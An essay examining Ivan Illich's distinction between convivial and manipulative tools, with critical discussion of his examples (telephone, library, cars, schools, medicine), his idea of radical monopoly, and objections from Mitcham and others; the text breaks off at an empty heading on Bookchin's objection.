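# Ivan Illich's distinction between convivial and manipulative tools

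## What did Illich mean by a tool, and why did he sort tools into two kinds?

The social critic Ivan Illich (1926–2002) distinguished convivial tools from manipulative ones in two short books, *Deschooling Society* (1971) and *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). He called a tool convivial if anyone can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they choose. A manipulative tool creates the demand it serves and makes its users adapt to it. Illich counted schools, hospitals and telephone networks as tools, along with hammers and machines, and he held that most of the tools around him did not allow convivial use.

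Illich came from Vienna and became a Catholic priest. In 1951 he began work in a New York parish, where he championed the Puerto Ricans moving into the neighbourhood, and a few years later he went to Puerto Rico as vice-rector of its Catholic university. The encyclopedia entry *Illich, Ivan*, by the philosopher of technology Carl Mitcham, traces Illich's criticism of economic and technological development to his work there. From 1961 to 1976 Illich was the leading figure at CIDOC, the Center for Intercultural Documentation in Cuernavaca, Mexico. His attacks on American missions in Latin America made him powerful enemies in the Church. *Ivan Illich as I Knew Him*, by his friend the broadcaster David Cayley, recounts that Illich withdrew from Church service after a formal inquisition in Rome in 1968 and a Vatican ban on CIDOC the next year.

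Both books came out of seminars at CIDOC. Illich presented parts of the first to participants, including the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, on Wednesday mornings in the spring and summer of 1970. The second grew out of conversations there in the summer of 1972, and Illich called it a progress report, offered for criticism.

### The institutional spectrum

Illich first drew the distinction in the fourth chapter of *Deschooling Society*, where he applied it only to institutions. He was arguing against futurists such as Herman Kahn and the followers of Buckminster Fuller, who looked to new technology for a better society. He thought more depended on the choice of institutions. He called institutions convivial if they help people act for themselves and manipulative if they keep people consuming. He placed the two types at opposite ends of a line, convivial on the left and manipulative on the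 right. He knew this was an odd use of political words and warned that people on the political left do not always oppose the institutions he put on the right.

Mail routes, telephones, subway lines, public markets, parks, sidewalks, sewers and drinking water are at the far left. Small bakeries, hand laundries, hairdressers, and some lawyers and music teachers are slightly closer to the centre. They compete for customers through personal contact and the quality of their work, and hardly advertise. Hotels and cafeterias are closer still. The big hotel chains spend heavily on their image, but a hotel sign still works much like a road sign, showing travellers where they can find a bed. Producers of staples and perishable goods are in the middle. They meet a general demand and add as much advertising and packaging as the market will bear.

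Illich places most other manufacturers of consumer goods well to the right, and car makers are his main example. General Motors and Ford produce a means of transport, but he argues that they also shape public taste until people experience their need for transport as a need for a private car and stop asking for buses. Schools are further right, close to the extreme. He puts the military, law enforcement by the FBI, jails, mental hospitals, nursing homes and orphanages at the extreme itself.

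Illich argues that institutions at the manipulative end produce the opposite of what they are meant to. Jails, he writes, once held people awaiting sentence or punishment. Societies have claimed only in the last two centuries that imprisonment improves character, and in his view jails have since made criminals out of people who merely failed to conform. He saw the American war in Vietnam as a similar case, because every rise in the body count made the United States more enemies. He gives no figures for the claim about jails, and it reads more as a provocation than a finding.

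The clearest sign of whether an institution is convivial or manipulative is how people come to use it. People use a convivial institution, such as a sidewalk, without needing to be persuaded. A manipulative institution spends much of its budget convincing people that they cannot live without its product or treatment, and at the extreme it takes them in by force, through committal or the draft.

Illich also distinguishes institutions by whether people naturally stop using them. Convivial institutions tend to be self-limiting; for example, a caller hangs up when the conversation is over. Manipulative ones tend to be addictive, either socially or psychologically. In social addiction, or escalation, the people in charge prescribe a larger dose when a smaller one has failed, as when poor results in school lead to more schooling. In psychological addiction, or habituation, consumers become hooked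 on having more and more.

Every institution has rules, but their purpose differs between the two ends of Illich's spectrum. The rules for a sidewalk or a park prevent abuses that would spoil it for other people, for example by banning obstructions on the pavement or limiting ball games to certain areas. Illich wanted similar laws to stop advertisers from abusing the mail. Toward the manipulative end, rules increasingly require people to consume or take part against their will, as compulsory school attendance does.

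These marks rest on a distinction Illich takes from Aristotle between making, which always has an end outside itself, and acting, which can be its own end. An institution moves to the left when its managers rebuild it so that people can do more, whereas rebuilding it to make more moves it to the right. Illich also uses the distinction to explain why institutions on the left were declining. A better mail service adds nothing to the power of the elite that runs it, because a postmaster has no say in what people write to each other.

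The marks of a manipulative institution do not always occur together. Illich observes that the law obliges everyone to go to school but compels nobody to drive, so car makers rank high on manufactured demand but low on compulsion. A hotel chain can advertise like an institution on the manipulative right of his spectrum without making its guests dependent on anything. Because the spectrum combines several marks into one line, placements near the middle depend on which mark a reader cares about most. Placements can also change over time, and Illich thought that public schools, social security systems, labour unions and the major churches had become manipulative during the 1960s.

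Illich later stopped using the political labels "left" and "right" for tools. In an essay from the later 1970s, which Cayley describes in *Illich as Revolutionary*, he kept those labels for the usual disputes over ownership and authority and put the choice of tools on a separate axis. A third axis ran from satisfaction in having things to satisfaction in doing and being.

### From institutions to tools

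Between the two books, the group at CIDOC had moved on from schools to medicine and transport. Illich writes in the introduction to the second book that they found mass-producing a service does damage much like that of overproducing goods. A society that wanted to limit industrial growth would have to limit both, so he needed a term that covered both. Mitcham (1991), in an essay also called *Tools for Conviviality*, points out that the new book's title came from the older contrast between convivial and manipulative institutions. The book's scope was much wider than that contrast. Illich had placed Ford and General Motors on his line in 1971, and by 1973 he could also judge the cars they made.

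Illich's definition of a tool (pages 20 and 21) includes simple hardware such as drills, pots, syringes and brooms, and large machines such as cars and power stations. He also includes factories, whether they produce corn flakes or electric current, and the systems that produce "education", "health", "knowledge" or "decisions" (the quotation marks are his). All of these are "rationally designed devices, be they artifacts or rules, codes or operators". He leaves out only what a given culture does not regard as open to rational design, such as basic food and implements, so what counts as a tool varies from one society to another. A marriage law is a tool under this definition, unlike a marriage custom that nobody thinks of as designed.

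The usual English word for the subject was "technology", which translators had used for both Martin Heidegger's *die Technik* and the French thinker Jacques Ellul's central term, *la technique*. Illich acknowledged a large debt to Ellul but found "tool" simpler and more concrete, according to Chastenet (2024) in *Tool & Technology*. Cayley also sees a practical advantage in "tool", because people can imagine changing their tools one at a time, whereas "technology" suggests one overwhelming whole that nobody can do much about.

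Illich describes the problem he wanted to solve on page 10. For a hundred years, he writes, industrial societies had experimented with making machines work for people and schooling people for a life in the service of machines, based on the hypothesis that machines could replace slaves. He thought the experiment had failed because machines used for that purpose had enslaved the people they were supposed to free. He concluded that people need "tools to work with rather than tools that 'work' for them".

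Illich gives no evidence on page 10 for so large a claim, and he makes it more carefully in the book's introduction. There he says that machines can take the place of slaves within limits, and that a new kind of serfdom begins beyond them. This version fits the rest of the book better, because on page 23 he calls it a mistake to think that a convivial society would have to do without all large tools and all centralised production.

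When machines are made to serve as slaves, people lose conviviality, which Illich defines on page 11 as the opposite of industrial productivity. He means free and creative dealings among people, and between people and their surroundings, as opposed to conditioned responses to demands from others or from a man-made environment. His shortest definition is "individual freedom realized in personal interdependence". The interdependence is easy to overlook. Cayley warns that Illich's talk of autonomy can sound individualistic, although the Latin roots of "conviviality" mean living together, and packaged goods and services can rob communities as well as individuals of their purposes.

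Illich gives the example of prisoners in rich countries, who often have access to more things and services than their families do. But they have no say in how those things are made and cannot decide what to do with them. He sees their punishment as the loss of conviviality, which reduces them to mere consumers.

"Convivial" was an awkward choice because in English it suggested tipsy good cheer, and Illich meant something much more sober. Friends advised him against it, but he wanted to continue a discussion that had begun with the Spanish form of the word (p. xxiv). He hoped to prevent confusion by applying it to tools and not to people. For people he used another unfashionable word, "austerity", which Thomas Aquinas had used to mean giving up only those enjoyments that distract from personal relations or destroy them.

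The choice also suited his method. "My subject is tools and not intentions", he writes on page 14, and on the next page he gives an example of behavior he attributes to tools. Policemen in patrol cars and accountants at computers look and act alike all over the world, while their poorer colleagues with a nightstick or a pen differ from region to region. On page 21, he describes convivial tools as those that give each user the greatest chance to shape the surroundings according to his or her own vision. Industrial tools, his other name for manipulative tools, let their designers decide what things mean for everyone else.

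Illich sorted tools for a political purpose. He wanted communities to have criteria for recognising when they were manipulating people for the sake of their tools, so that they could then set limits. He thought the politics of his day lacked such criteria because people argued about who owned the factories. Since Stalin, he writes, socialists had measured progress by output, just as capitalists did. As long as people condemned the Ford Motor Company only for making Ford rich, they would keep believing that the same factory could make the public rich. He says on page 24 that a convivial society needs a balance between tools that create the demands they satisfy and tools that help people pursue their own goals, so he did not propose to abolish every manipulative tool.

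### One word for hammers and school systems

Mitcham thinks highly of the book but doubts that the single word "tool" can cover both objects and institutions. He argues that they become convivial or manipulative in quite different ways and need different kinds of analysis. For a physical object, he would ask where the energy comes from and who or what guides it. A woodcutter powers an axe with his own strength and can feel in his arms that the blade is dull. Once the energy comes from outside the body, the user becomes an operator who has to judge the work by gauges and measurements. These questions explain little about a school system, so there Mitcham would look at how many dealings individuals have with one another and at the bureaucratic chain of command. He finds an equally broad idea of tools in the American pragmatist John Dewey, who treated even rational inquiry as a kind of tool.

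Illich's definition ends with his reason for using one word, which is that people design a school curriculum or a marriage law as purposely as they design a road network. That likeness is enough for his politics, because people can also redesign or limit what they have designed. Separate words would also have brought back a habit he wanted to break. As Chastenet notes, Illich thought critics had attended to the overconsumption of goods and neglected the equal need to limit services.

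But this reason concerns how curricula and roads come into being, and Mitcham's objection concerns what they do to people afterwards. Illich's own examples give the objection some support. When he discusses dentists' drills on page 22, he blames the licence that reserves them for one profession, and adds that such a restriction changes the nature of the tool very little. That point depends on treating the drill and the licence as different sorts of thing. In other cases the device and the rules governing it are hard to separate, since a road network consists of traffic law as much as paving. The broad word "tool" is useful for asking which devices a society ought to limit, but much less useful for explaining how any one of them comes to control people.

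According to Cayley, Illich came to believe during the 1980s that an age of tools, which had begun around the twelfth century, was giving way to an age of systems. He no longer considered the computer a tool in the older sense, because he thought its operator becomes part of the system, whereas the user of a tool stands apart from it.

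## What makes a tool convivial?

On page 22 of *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich defines a convivial tool as one that anybody can easily use, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they choose themselves. He adds four conditions: one person's use of the tool does not stop another from using it equally, nobody needs a certificate before using it, its existence does not oblige anyone to use it, and it allows people to express their own meaning in what they do. Illich does not explain or rank these conditions, so most of their meaning comes from the examples in his two books.

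### Ease, skill and certificates

A tool can be easy to use in Illich's sense and still take time to learn. He calls the alphabet and the printing press "almost ideally convivial" (p. 64), although most people need years to learn to read and write well. He considers them convivial because almost anybody can learn to use them for their own purposes, they need only cheap materials, and people are free to use them or not. They are also hard for outsiders to control, and he points out that even the Soviet government could not stop people from circulating subversive typescripts. He thinks that with suitable social arrangements, most people would grow up able to read without going to school (p. 35).

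Illich describes crafts similarly on page 58. Where convivial tools prevail, anyone can understand what a goldsmith does by watching, but doing it well usually takes a long apprenticeship. "Needs little training" is therefore only a rough summary of the test, because a tool can demand great skill and still be easy in his sense if ordinary people can acquire that skill.

Requiring certificates can keep out people who already have the skill. In *Deschooling Society*, Illich recalls the radio repairmen of the 1940s, most of them unschooled in the work, who reached the interior of Latin America no more than two years after the radios did. He would let employers select people by a test of typing, driving or operating a hydraulic crane, as long as they ignored the candidates' schooling. This is looser than the wording on page 22 of his later book, *Tools for Conviviality*, since a test that everyone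 must pass before driving is still a kind of prior certification.

Medicine is a harder case. Illich thought laymen could diagnose and treat most curable sickness. A seventeen-year-old friend of his was tried for treating some 130 schoolmates for venereal disease. The judge acquitted her on a technicality after expert counsel compared her performance with that of the US Health Service (pp. 34–35). She retested all her patients after six weeks, which Illich says was not standard anywhere in the country. The story suggests an uncertified person can be competent, but one success is little evidence of how often untrained healers would do harm. Illich conceded that there would sometimes be quacks but argued that the damage done by professionals was growing.

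### The other conditions

Whether anybody can use a tool depends partly on its cost. Illich objects on page 42 that cars and air conditioners are too expensive for people to have on equal terms outside a few very rich societies.

The freedom to use a tool as seldom as one likes includes the freedom to stop. *Postscript* (Mitcham, 2023) quotes Illich's friend, the philosopher Jean Robert, who writes that tools are compatible with freedom if people can take them up and put them down. The condition that a tool must not oblige people to use it also protects those who never took it up. Such an obligation can exist without a law. In *Deschooling Society*, for example, Illich remarks that a man without a car in Los Angeles may be almost immobilised.

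Illich is less clear about how versatile a tool must be for its users to choose their own purpose. He complains that household machines are so specialised that they offer no more freedom than much simpler hand tools (p. 42). But a spindle also does only one job, and he lists it among the hand tools, most of which he considers suitable for convivial use. He seems to care more about who decides what a job is for than about how many jobs a tool can do.

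The condition that one person's use of a tool must not hinder another's rests on a principle of justice. On page 41 Illich describes a just society as one that limits a person's liberty only where other people's equal liberty requires it. Mitcham compares this with John Stuart Mill's principle that society may interfere with people only to prevent harm to others, but he sees a gap in how Illich extends it to tools, because a rule against restricting other people's freedom does not give a reason to build things that enlarge it.

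Illich distinguishes work, labour and operation to explain how a tool can leave room for a person's own meaning (pp. 32–33). Some tools suit independent and imaginative work, others serve mostly for labour, and some are machines that people can only operate. Labour itself is for sale, whereas only the result of convivial work can be sold. People have to earn the right to operate a machine through schooling and tests, so operation both lacks self-expression and requires certificates.

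The philosopher Anthony Weston condensed the tests into three in a 1989 article, which Mitcham summarises. A tool is convivial if people can choose it freely, if it is an active expression of personal life, and if no professional elite monopolises it. These tests leave out the tool's effect on other people. A driver might say that a private car meets all three, even though it pushes pedestrians off the road.

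### The telephone

The telephone is Illich's first example of an institution that is convivial by its structure, and it passes most of the tests easily. Anybody who can afford a coin can dial, and nobody needs a certificate. Callers can do business, declare love or pick a quarrel. Officials cannot decide what people say, though they can invade or protect the privacy of a call.

*Deschooling Society* gives Illich's remaining reasons for considering the telephone convivial. He argues that the charges were small and that lowering them would not change the nature of the system. The only skill callers need is speaking the other person's language, which anyone who wants to make the call can already do. Only teenagers, he writes, use the telephone for the sheer pleasure of talking. If the telephone is not the best way to reach someone, people write a letter or take a trip, so they don't have to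 use it.

Illich contrasts the telephone with the highway, which is also a network that people pay to use. Using a highway takes a vehicle as well as the ability to drive, so he calls highways false public utilities, which mainly serve the owners of cars, trucks and buses.

The telephone less clearly meets the condition that one person's use must not hinder another's. When computers keep the lines busy, fewer people can talk. Illich blames the telephone company for this and calls it a misuse of a licence meant for conversation between people. He had asked for legislation against it in *Deschooling Society*. But heavy users can crowd out others on any network with limited lines, so the telephone meets this condition only under suitable rules.

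The telephone also needs central administration, even if it serves a single area (p. 23). None of the tests on page 22 rules this out. Still, Illich praised the alphabet partly because outsiders cannot easily control it. A telephone company can cut off a subscriber, so by that standard the telephone is less convivial than writing.

A more awkward passage comes on page 59, where Illich names the telephone and television as things that city people can operate without seeing how they work. He had already complained in *Deschooling Society* that anyone who tries to find out what makes a telephone ring is warned that it will break. The tests on page 22 cover using a tool but not understanding it. Mitcham thinks that understanding belongs to conviviality, because people can learn by trial and error both how to use a convivial tool and how it works. The political theorist Langdon Winner likewise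 proposed in 1977 judging technologies partly by whether non-experts can understand them. Weston matches Winner's guideline with Illich's objection to professional monopolies, which is reasonable because people who do not understand a device depend on specialists when it fails.

Automated calls are still a problem. *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (ConsumerAffairs, 2026) cites an estimate by the call-protection company YouMail that Americans received more than 4.35 billion robocalls that month, 49% of them telemarketing or suspected scams. Such calls are probably one reason people stop answering. *Most Americans don't answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers* (Pew Research Center, 2020) found that only 19% of Americans generally picked up such calls, so honest strangers also have trouble getting through. In November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission voted to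 deny several Chinese telecom firms direct access to US phone numbers, partly to prevent scam calls (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). Smartphone users may also find it hard to put their phones down. *Playing Telephone*, in The Common Reader, describes a smartphone that its owner can't part with because of everything it does besides calls, and a landline handset that sits in its cradle between calls and collects no data.

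### The library

Illich writes on page 65 that the library, at its best, is the prototype of a convivial tool. Readers can come with their own questions and choose what to take from the shelf. He wanted people to set up similar collections of tapes, pictures and records, as well as simple laboratories with the instruments used for most of the major scientific breakthroughs of the nineteenth century.

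Illich also thought that libraries had become part of the school system. As they got "better", the books moved from handy shelves into huge stores, and first a reference librarian and then a computer came between readers and books. His example is the New York Public Library, which he says had become so expensive to run that it opened only from ten to six on weekdays and for part of Saturday. Its books had therefore become a specialised tool for people living on grants that kept them away from work and school.

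Illich gives no figures for the library's costs, and a cut in its funds could also lead to short opening hours. But the example shows that a tool's conviviality depends partly on the arrangements around it, because a reader with a day job could no longer use the same books as often as he liked.

Illich had written more favourably of reference librarians in *Deschooling Society*, where he wanted the staff of his proposed learning centres to resemble custodians, museum guides or reference librarians more than teachers, since they would direct people to whatever they were looking for. The two passages are compatible if the librarian helps those who ask and leaves everyone else free to browse, but Illich does not say so.

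Teachers cited the declining use of libraries as evidence that people learn little from free access to materials. Illich replied that people stayed away because schools had trained them to demand teaching, and because libraries were now organised as "formidable teaching devices". He may be right, but he offers no comparison with people who had not been to school, and without one his explanation could account for almost any fall in library use.

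### Television and the tape recorder

In "Learning Webs", the sixth chapter of *Deschooling Society*, Illich compares television with the tape recorder, which he says uses the same level of technology. Bolivia then had a government-financed television station, built six years earlier, and no more than 7,000 sets for four million citizens. He claims that the money tied up in television throughout Latin America could have bought a tape recorder for every fifth adult, an almost unlimited library of recorded tapes with outlets in remote villages, and plenty of blank tapes.

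Illich gives no source or prices for any of this. The Bolivian figures suggest how few people the station reached, but they do not help to check the claim about tape recorders, which covers all of Latin America. His main point does not depend on the sums. A tape recorder lets people who cannot write record their opinions, keep them and pass them on, whereas television lets politicians, educators or sponsors decide what everyone else should see.

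A television set does well on several of the tests because it is easy to operate, viewers can switch it off, and they need no certificate. It does badly on purpose and meaning, since viewers can only choose among programmes that other people have made. Mitcham describes a shift from active use to passive consumption as electronic communication moves from the telephone to radio and then to television. Counting how many tests a tool passes would therefore be misleading.

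### Hand tools, power tools and the level of technology

Illich also sorts tools by the energy that moves them (pp. 21–22). Hand tools run on human energy. They include versatile tools such as pocket knives and specialised ones such as looms and pedal-driven sewing machines. Even a transport system can be a hand tool if it consists of bicycles, pushcarts and rickshaws, with roads and repair stations to suit them.

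Power tools get at least part of their energy from outside the body. A ploughman with oxen, or a carpenter with a power saw, still works with that source. The pilot of a jet plane contributes hardly any of its power and has become an operator who follows data from a computer.

Most hand tools lend themselves to convivial use unless an institution restricts them. Illich says on page 42 that most power tools of his day favoured central control. Workers in an industrial plant, and most of the engineers, had no choice over what to do with the energy they managed. But he counted some power tools as convivial. On page 40 he includes power drills and mechanised pushcarts among the convivial tools that people should be able to get for building their own houses.

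Illich says the distinction between convivial and manipulative tools is in principle independent of the level of technology (p. 22). He considers the telephone, the mails and a typical Mexican market all convivial. The telephone is a product of advanced engineering, the mails need little technology but a lot of organisation, and the market runs by custom with very little planning.

Mitcham doubts this claim. He thinks Illich's analysis implies that traditional tools are inherently more convivial than modern machines. A power tool turns its user into an operator, and it also creates new inequalities by giving some people control over more energy than others.

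Illich's book contains several counterexamples besides the telephone. He calls birth-control devices a paradigm for modern convivial tools (p. 67), because they put science into instruments that any reasonably prudent person can handle after some instruction. They are also cheap and suit different beliefs and situations. But they do not fit his tests perfectly, since he writes that, to be effective, some must be used by every adult and many must be used every day. That is hard to reconcile with his test that people can use a tool as seldom as they like. He also suggests that laypeople whose hands are trained by weaving saris could perform sterilisations as carefully as doctors, but he gives no evidence on the results.

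Illich did not think that older societies had been more convivial. He writes that before the steel axe, the pump, the bicycle and the nylon fishing line, labour was so inefficient that some people could live convivially only if others lived in servitude (p. 20). He believed that only modern science had made it possible to design tools that were both convivial and efficient (p. 33).

Part of this dispute comes from treating advanced design and high energy use as the same thing. The telephone, the tape recorder and the contraceptive are products of modern science, but none of them gives its user control over much energy. Mitcham's objection is strong for jet planes and industrial plants but much weaker for these devices. He concedes that kitchen appliances and personal computers may restore some of the individual control that large steam-powered machines took away. Illich's claim therefore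 holds fairly well if "level of technology" means how sophisticated a tool is, but poorly if it means how much energy the tool uses.

### A balance of tools

Conviviality is a matter of degree, since a tool fosters it only "to the extent" that it passes the tests. Illich did not expect every useful tool to be highly convivial. Trains must run on tracks and stop on schedule, and an oceangoing ship serves one purpose (p. 23). Sailing clippers might even be more specialised for one route than modern tankers. He also thought it almost certain that people in some countries would not commonly produce electricity in their backyards during the transition to a convivial society.

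He therefore applies the tests to all of a society's tools taken together (p. 24). A convivial society can keep schools, as long as they do not form a compulsory system that denies privileges to dropouts. It can have some high-speed transport between cities if this does not impose equally high speeds on every other route. It can also have television if society as a whole does not turn everyone into a "compulsory voyeur".

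Illich distinguished distributive justice, which concerns people's shares in what their tools produce, from participatory justice, which concerns their part in using and controlling the tools. He thought that communities' history, ideals and resources could justify different balances between creativity and affluence. Some would probably accept limits on creativity in return for greater affluence.

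Illich also wanted to exclude some tools altogether. On page 26 he lists networks of multilane highways, strip mines, compulsory school systems and long-range, wide-band transmitters as destructive no matter who owns them. Including transmitters is hard to reconcile with his tolerance of television two pages earlier, unless he meant only local stations there. He does not say how a community should settle such a case, and he warns against applying his criteria mechanically.

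## How does a tool come to control the people who use it?

Most of the tools Illich condemned had once been useful. Motor vehicles took people to places they could not reach on foot, and medicine cured diseases that had killed earlier generations. He thought such tools came to control people as they grew, and *Tools for Conviviality* describes three ways this happens. A tool can grow until it defeats its own purpose, it can leave people with no other way to meet a need, and it can make them depend on instruction to live with it.

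### The two watersheds

Illich begins the book with medicine (pp. 1–7). He dates its first watershed to about 1913, when a patient with a standard disease began to have a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a medical graduate. Clean water saved infants from diarrhoea, quinine controlled malaria, and insulin let diabetics treat themselves. Many of these remedies were simple, but Illich argues that the simpler they became, the more the medical profession insisted on keeping them to itself and the longer it made people train before using them.

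Illich puts the second watershed in the mid-1950s. Medicine approached it when each extension of professional care brought less benefit, and passed it when further extensions meant more suffering for more people. His examples include drug-resistant microbes, genetic damage from prenatal X-rays and patients who survived a few more months attached to machines. Demand for doctors also outgrew supply. Once professionals had excluded mothers, aunts and other laypeople from looking after the sick, families needed doctors for things they had once done themselves. The usual response was to spend more on the same kind of care.

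Illich thought that education, social work, transport and even the mails had followed the same course (p. 7). Fifteen pages later he praises the mails as convivial, and he does not explain how the two claims fit together. On page 23 he connects the watersheds to his main distinction by saying that an institution tends to become highly manipulative as it moves toward the second watershed. By then, for example, it costs more to make teaching possible than to teach.

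Steam trains let ordinary people of the 1860s travel at the speed of a royal coach. Illich writes that vehicles eventually created more distance than they bridged, and that society spent more time on traffic than it saved.

Illich's most detailed example is Mexico (pp. 36–37). Under President Lázaro Cárdenas in the 1930s, dirt roads connected the villages, and tough, simple trucks ran on them at well below twenty miles an hour. Passengers sat on wooden benches, with merchandise in the back and on the roof, so a farmer could ride to market with his pig. Within a few years about 80% of the population had access to motor transport. After 1945 the money went into highways between a few major centres. Fast cars and specialised trucks took over there, pushing the old trucks into the mountains and swamps. In most areas the farmer now had to sell his pig to a meat merchant's trucker or take a bus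 to market without it, while his taxes helped to pay for the highways.

Illich cites an unnamed study of two large Mexican states, which found that less than 1% of the population travelled more than fifteen miles in any one hour during 1970. This suggests that few people benefited from high speeds, but his argument depends on villagers having become less mobile, which the finding does not show.

In *Energy and Equity* (1973), an essay first published in the French newspaper *Le Monde*, Illich identified the turning point as a speed. Once some public utility went faster than 15 miles per hour, he wrote, equity declined and both time and space became scarcer. This threshold fits the Mexican trucks fairly well but fits his history of the railways badly, because trains already ran faster than that in the 1860s, when he says they did good.

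### A driver's real speed

The essay also contains a calculation meant to show that cars waste the time they seem to save. Illich estimates that the "model American male" devotes more than 1,600 hours a year to his car. This includes driving, idling and parking, plus the hours he works to pay for the car, petrol, tolls, insurance, taxes and tickets. It leaves out time in hospitals, traffic courts and garages, as the excerpt *Ivan Illich on Cars* shows. In those hours the man travels 7,500 miles:

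7,500 miles ÷ 1,600 hours = 4.7 miles per hour

Illich gives the result as "less than five miles per hour", only slightly faster than walking. According to an article on the website Resilience, the same method works for a whole society if one divides the distance everyone travels by all the time that goes into cars and roads.

The division is correct, but 1,600 hours looks high, and Illich does not break it down. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the man would spend 300 hours driving. He would have to spend the other 1,300 idling, parking and earning money for the car, although a full-time job takes only about 2,000 hours a year. If those took only 500 hours, his real speed would be 7,500 ÷ 800, or 9.4 miles per hour. That is still about the pace of a leisurely cyclist, so the main point holds even if the estimate is far too high. The result also depends on income, since a man who earns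 twice as much works half as many hours to pay for the same car.

Illich's comparison with people who walk is weaker. In a longer excerpt, *Bicycles and Cars* (2013), he says that people in countries without a transport industry spend only 3 to 8% of their society's time budget on traffic. If he means waking time, 8% is about 470 hours a year. At four miles per hour, a walker would cover less than 1,900 miles in that time, a quarter of the driver's distance. The driver therefore travels much further in return for his time, though this is little gain if cars have made most of the extra miles necessary.

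### Radical monopoly

Illich called this kind of control a radical monopoly, and he thought cars had established one (pp. 51–57). An ordinary monopoly restricts people to one brand. Coca-Cola might control the soft-drink market in Nicaragua, but a thirsty person there can still drink water or beer. A monopoly becomes radical when one type of product takes over how a need is met and shuts out what people could do for themselves. In Los Angeles, traffic hinders walking whether the cars are Fords or Chevrolets.

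Cars come to control people by changing the places where people live. Highways cut through populated areas and take up land, so destinations become harder to reach on foot or by bicycle, and more people need cars. Illich separates this harm from pollution and accidents, and thinks even clean public buses would cause it if they went fast enough. In Thailand, builders filled in major canals to make roads, and families lost the use of the rice boats that had let them travel independently (p. 38).

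Illich finds the same pattern in Mexican funerals. A generation before he wrote, families needed only a gravedigger and a priest, and did everything else themselves. Undertakers in the cities had trouble finding customers until they gained control of new cemeteries and began selling packages that included the coffin, the service and embalming. By then, legislators were making the undertakers' services compulsory.

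Housing is a less clear case. In Massachusetts, owners had built 32% of one-family homes themselves in 1945, but only 11% in 1970 (p. 40). Illich blames unions, building codes, mortgage rules and markets, and notes that the tools and materials for self-building had improved. But incomes had also risen, and some people may have preferred to buy a house. His figures do not separate people who lost the ability to build from people who no longer wanted to.

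A radical monopoly is hard to end because everybody helps to maintain it. Illich observes that many more people are against cars than are against driving them, since each driver considers the effect of one more car insignificant. Consumer groups can increase society's dependence on cars by winning safer cars and wider roads, which also frustrate those who would rather walk. He expects people to accept the sacrifices needed to end the monopoly only if they come to see that they lose more by keeping it.

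### Overprogramming and schools

A radical monopoly also changes what people have to learn. Illich distinguishes between two kinds of learning (p. 57). People pick up some things, such as their mother tongue, from each other and from using convivial tools, and they learn other things through deliberate training. Every society needs some of both. But as tools become more specialised, other people design more of what each person must know, and people learn less from their own activity. Illich calls this overprogramming. Accountants, for instance, must retrain for each new generation of computers.

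Illich gives an example from Venezuela and Brazil, where the police removed people from their shantytowns and resettled them in high-rise flats (p. 63). Social workers then had to teach them not to keep pigs on eleventh-floor balconies or grow beans in their bathtubs. If they had built their own housing, they could have learned about new materials and systems while they worked. Transport also requires training, both for truck drivers and for the mechanics who repaired Ford's cars.

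Schools bear much of the cost of this training, and Illich considered them an even stronger example of a false public utility than highways. A school system lets everyone in at the bottom, but it makes people compete for lifelong privileges, and those who drop out learn to believe that people with more education deserve more (p. 41). Taxpayers who fail the selection help pay for it but are shut out of the better jobs. Illich attributes this power more to discrimination against the unschooled and teachers' control over learning materials than to truancy laws (p. 55).

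He also argues that pupils learn from the routine of school, regardless of what the teacher says. Hundreds of hours of compulsory classes teach them that people gain value by consuming more instruction and that anything a large institution produces must be worth having (pp. 61–62). People who have learned this would see a radical monopoly's product as the only way to meet the need, which would explain why they rarely object to the monopoly.

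Illich supports these claims with examples but no measurements. A modern city dweller also knows a great deal that a villager did not, and Illich gives no way to compare what each has learned for themselves.

### Testing the dates and forecasts

Medicine as a whole probably did not begin to do more harm than good in the 1950s, the decade in which Illich placed its second watershed. American life expectancy rose from just under 70 years in 1955 to more than 78 by 2010, while infant deaths fell from about 26 to about 6 per thousand births. These figures alone do not refute him, because he credited most of the earlier fall in deaths to sanitation, farming and other changes outside medicine. But doctors clearly contributed to the later improvement. A measles vaccine became available in 1963, for example, and drugs for high blood pressure helped reduce deaths from heart disease and stroke. Illich's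 warning about drug-resistant microbes, however, has held up well.

Illich guarded against challenges to his dates by writing that his argument did not strictly require the years 1913 and 1955 (p. 6). He also wrote that society had no numerical standard for adding up harms such as loneliness, illusion and prolonged suffering (p. 7). Without such a standard, mortality figures alone cannot prove him wrong, but he also cannot show that the harm outweighed the benefit.

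His forecast about food was more definite. On page 44 he wrote that population growth and the failure of the green revolution (the spread of high-yield grain) guaranteed that feeding people now would "escalate starvation by 1985". Instead, world food production grew faster than population in those years, and the share of people who went hungry fell. The Ethiopian famine of 1983–85 killed hundreds of thousands, but it does not support his claim that feeding people leads to more starvation, because its main causes were drought, civil war and government policy.

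Illich was partly right about birth control. He predicted that official programmes would escalate to forced sterilisation and abortion (p. 66). The Indian government did pressure or force many people into sterilisation during the Emergency of 1975–77, and Chinese officials imposed both under the one-child policy. But he also said that such programmes must fail, whereas birth rates fell in many countries, often without compulsion.

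The failed forecast mostly weakens Illich's argument for urgency. He wanted to limit tools for the sake of three values, survival, justice and self-defined work (p. 13). He thought people had to recognise a convivial society as necessary for survival, and that showing it was attractive or just would not be enough (pp. 43–44). His arguments from justice and work do not depend on a coming famine. Under a radical monopoly, someone who cannot reach a job without a car has lost a freedom whether or not transport has passed a second watershed. The idea of watersheds is still useful for asking whether one more highway lane or medical test would do more good than harm, but Illich did not show that whole institutions had passed the second watershed together.

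### Does it matter who owns the tool?

Illich thought that tools such as multilane highways would be no less destructive under a different owner, even a workers' commune (p. 26). He cared more about which tools people could control in the public interest than about whether private control of a useful tool served that interest. He even thought the idea of ownership did not apply to a tool nobody could control.

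Illich's best example is speed. He writes that in capitalist countries, how often people can cover great distances depends on what they can pay, while in socialist countries their speed depends on how important the bureaucracy considers them (p. 38). Someone on foot is at a disadvantage in both. In a later preface to *Energy and Equity*, Illich argues that a technology can embody the values of the society that invented it so strongly that those values come to dominate every society that adopts it.

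Public provision can also increase the pressure to use a tool. In a market economy, a man who treats his flu by staying in bed loses only income. Illich argues that if the state provides free medicine and sets national targets, moral guardians can accuse the same man of sabotaging the national effort (p. 57).

This is convincing for highways but less so for transport in general. Whoever runs a city's buses decides whether they serve poor districts, and people without cars are much better off if they do. Illich left room for such differences. On page 43 he says that public ownership of resources and the means of production must be complemented by public decisions about the structure of tools, so he was adding a demand to the socialist programme, not rejecting it.

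### Bookchin's objection

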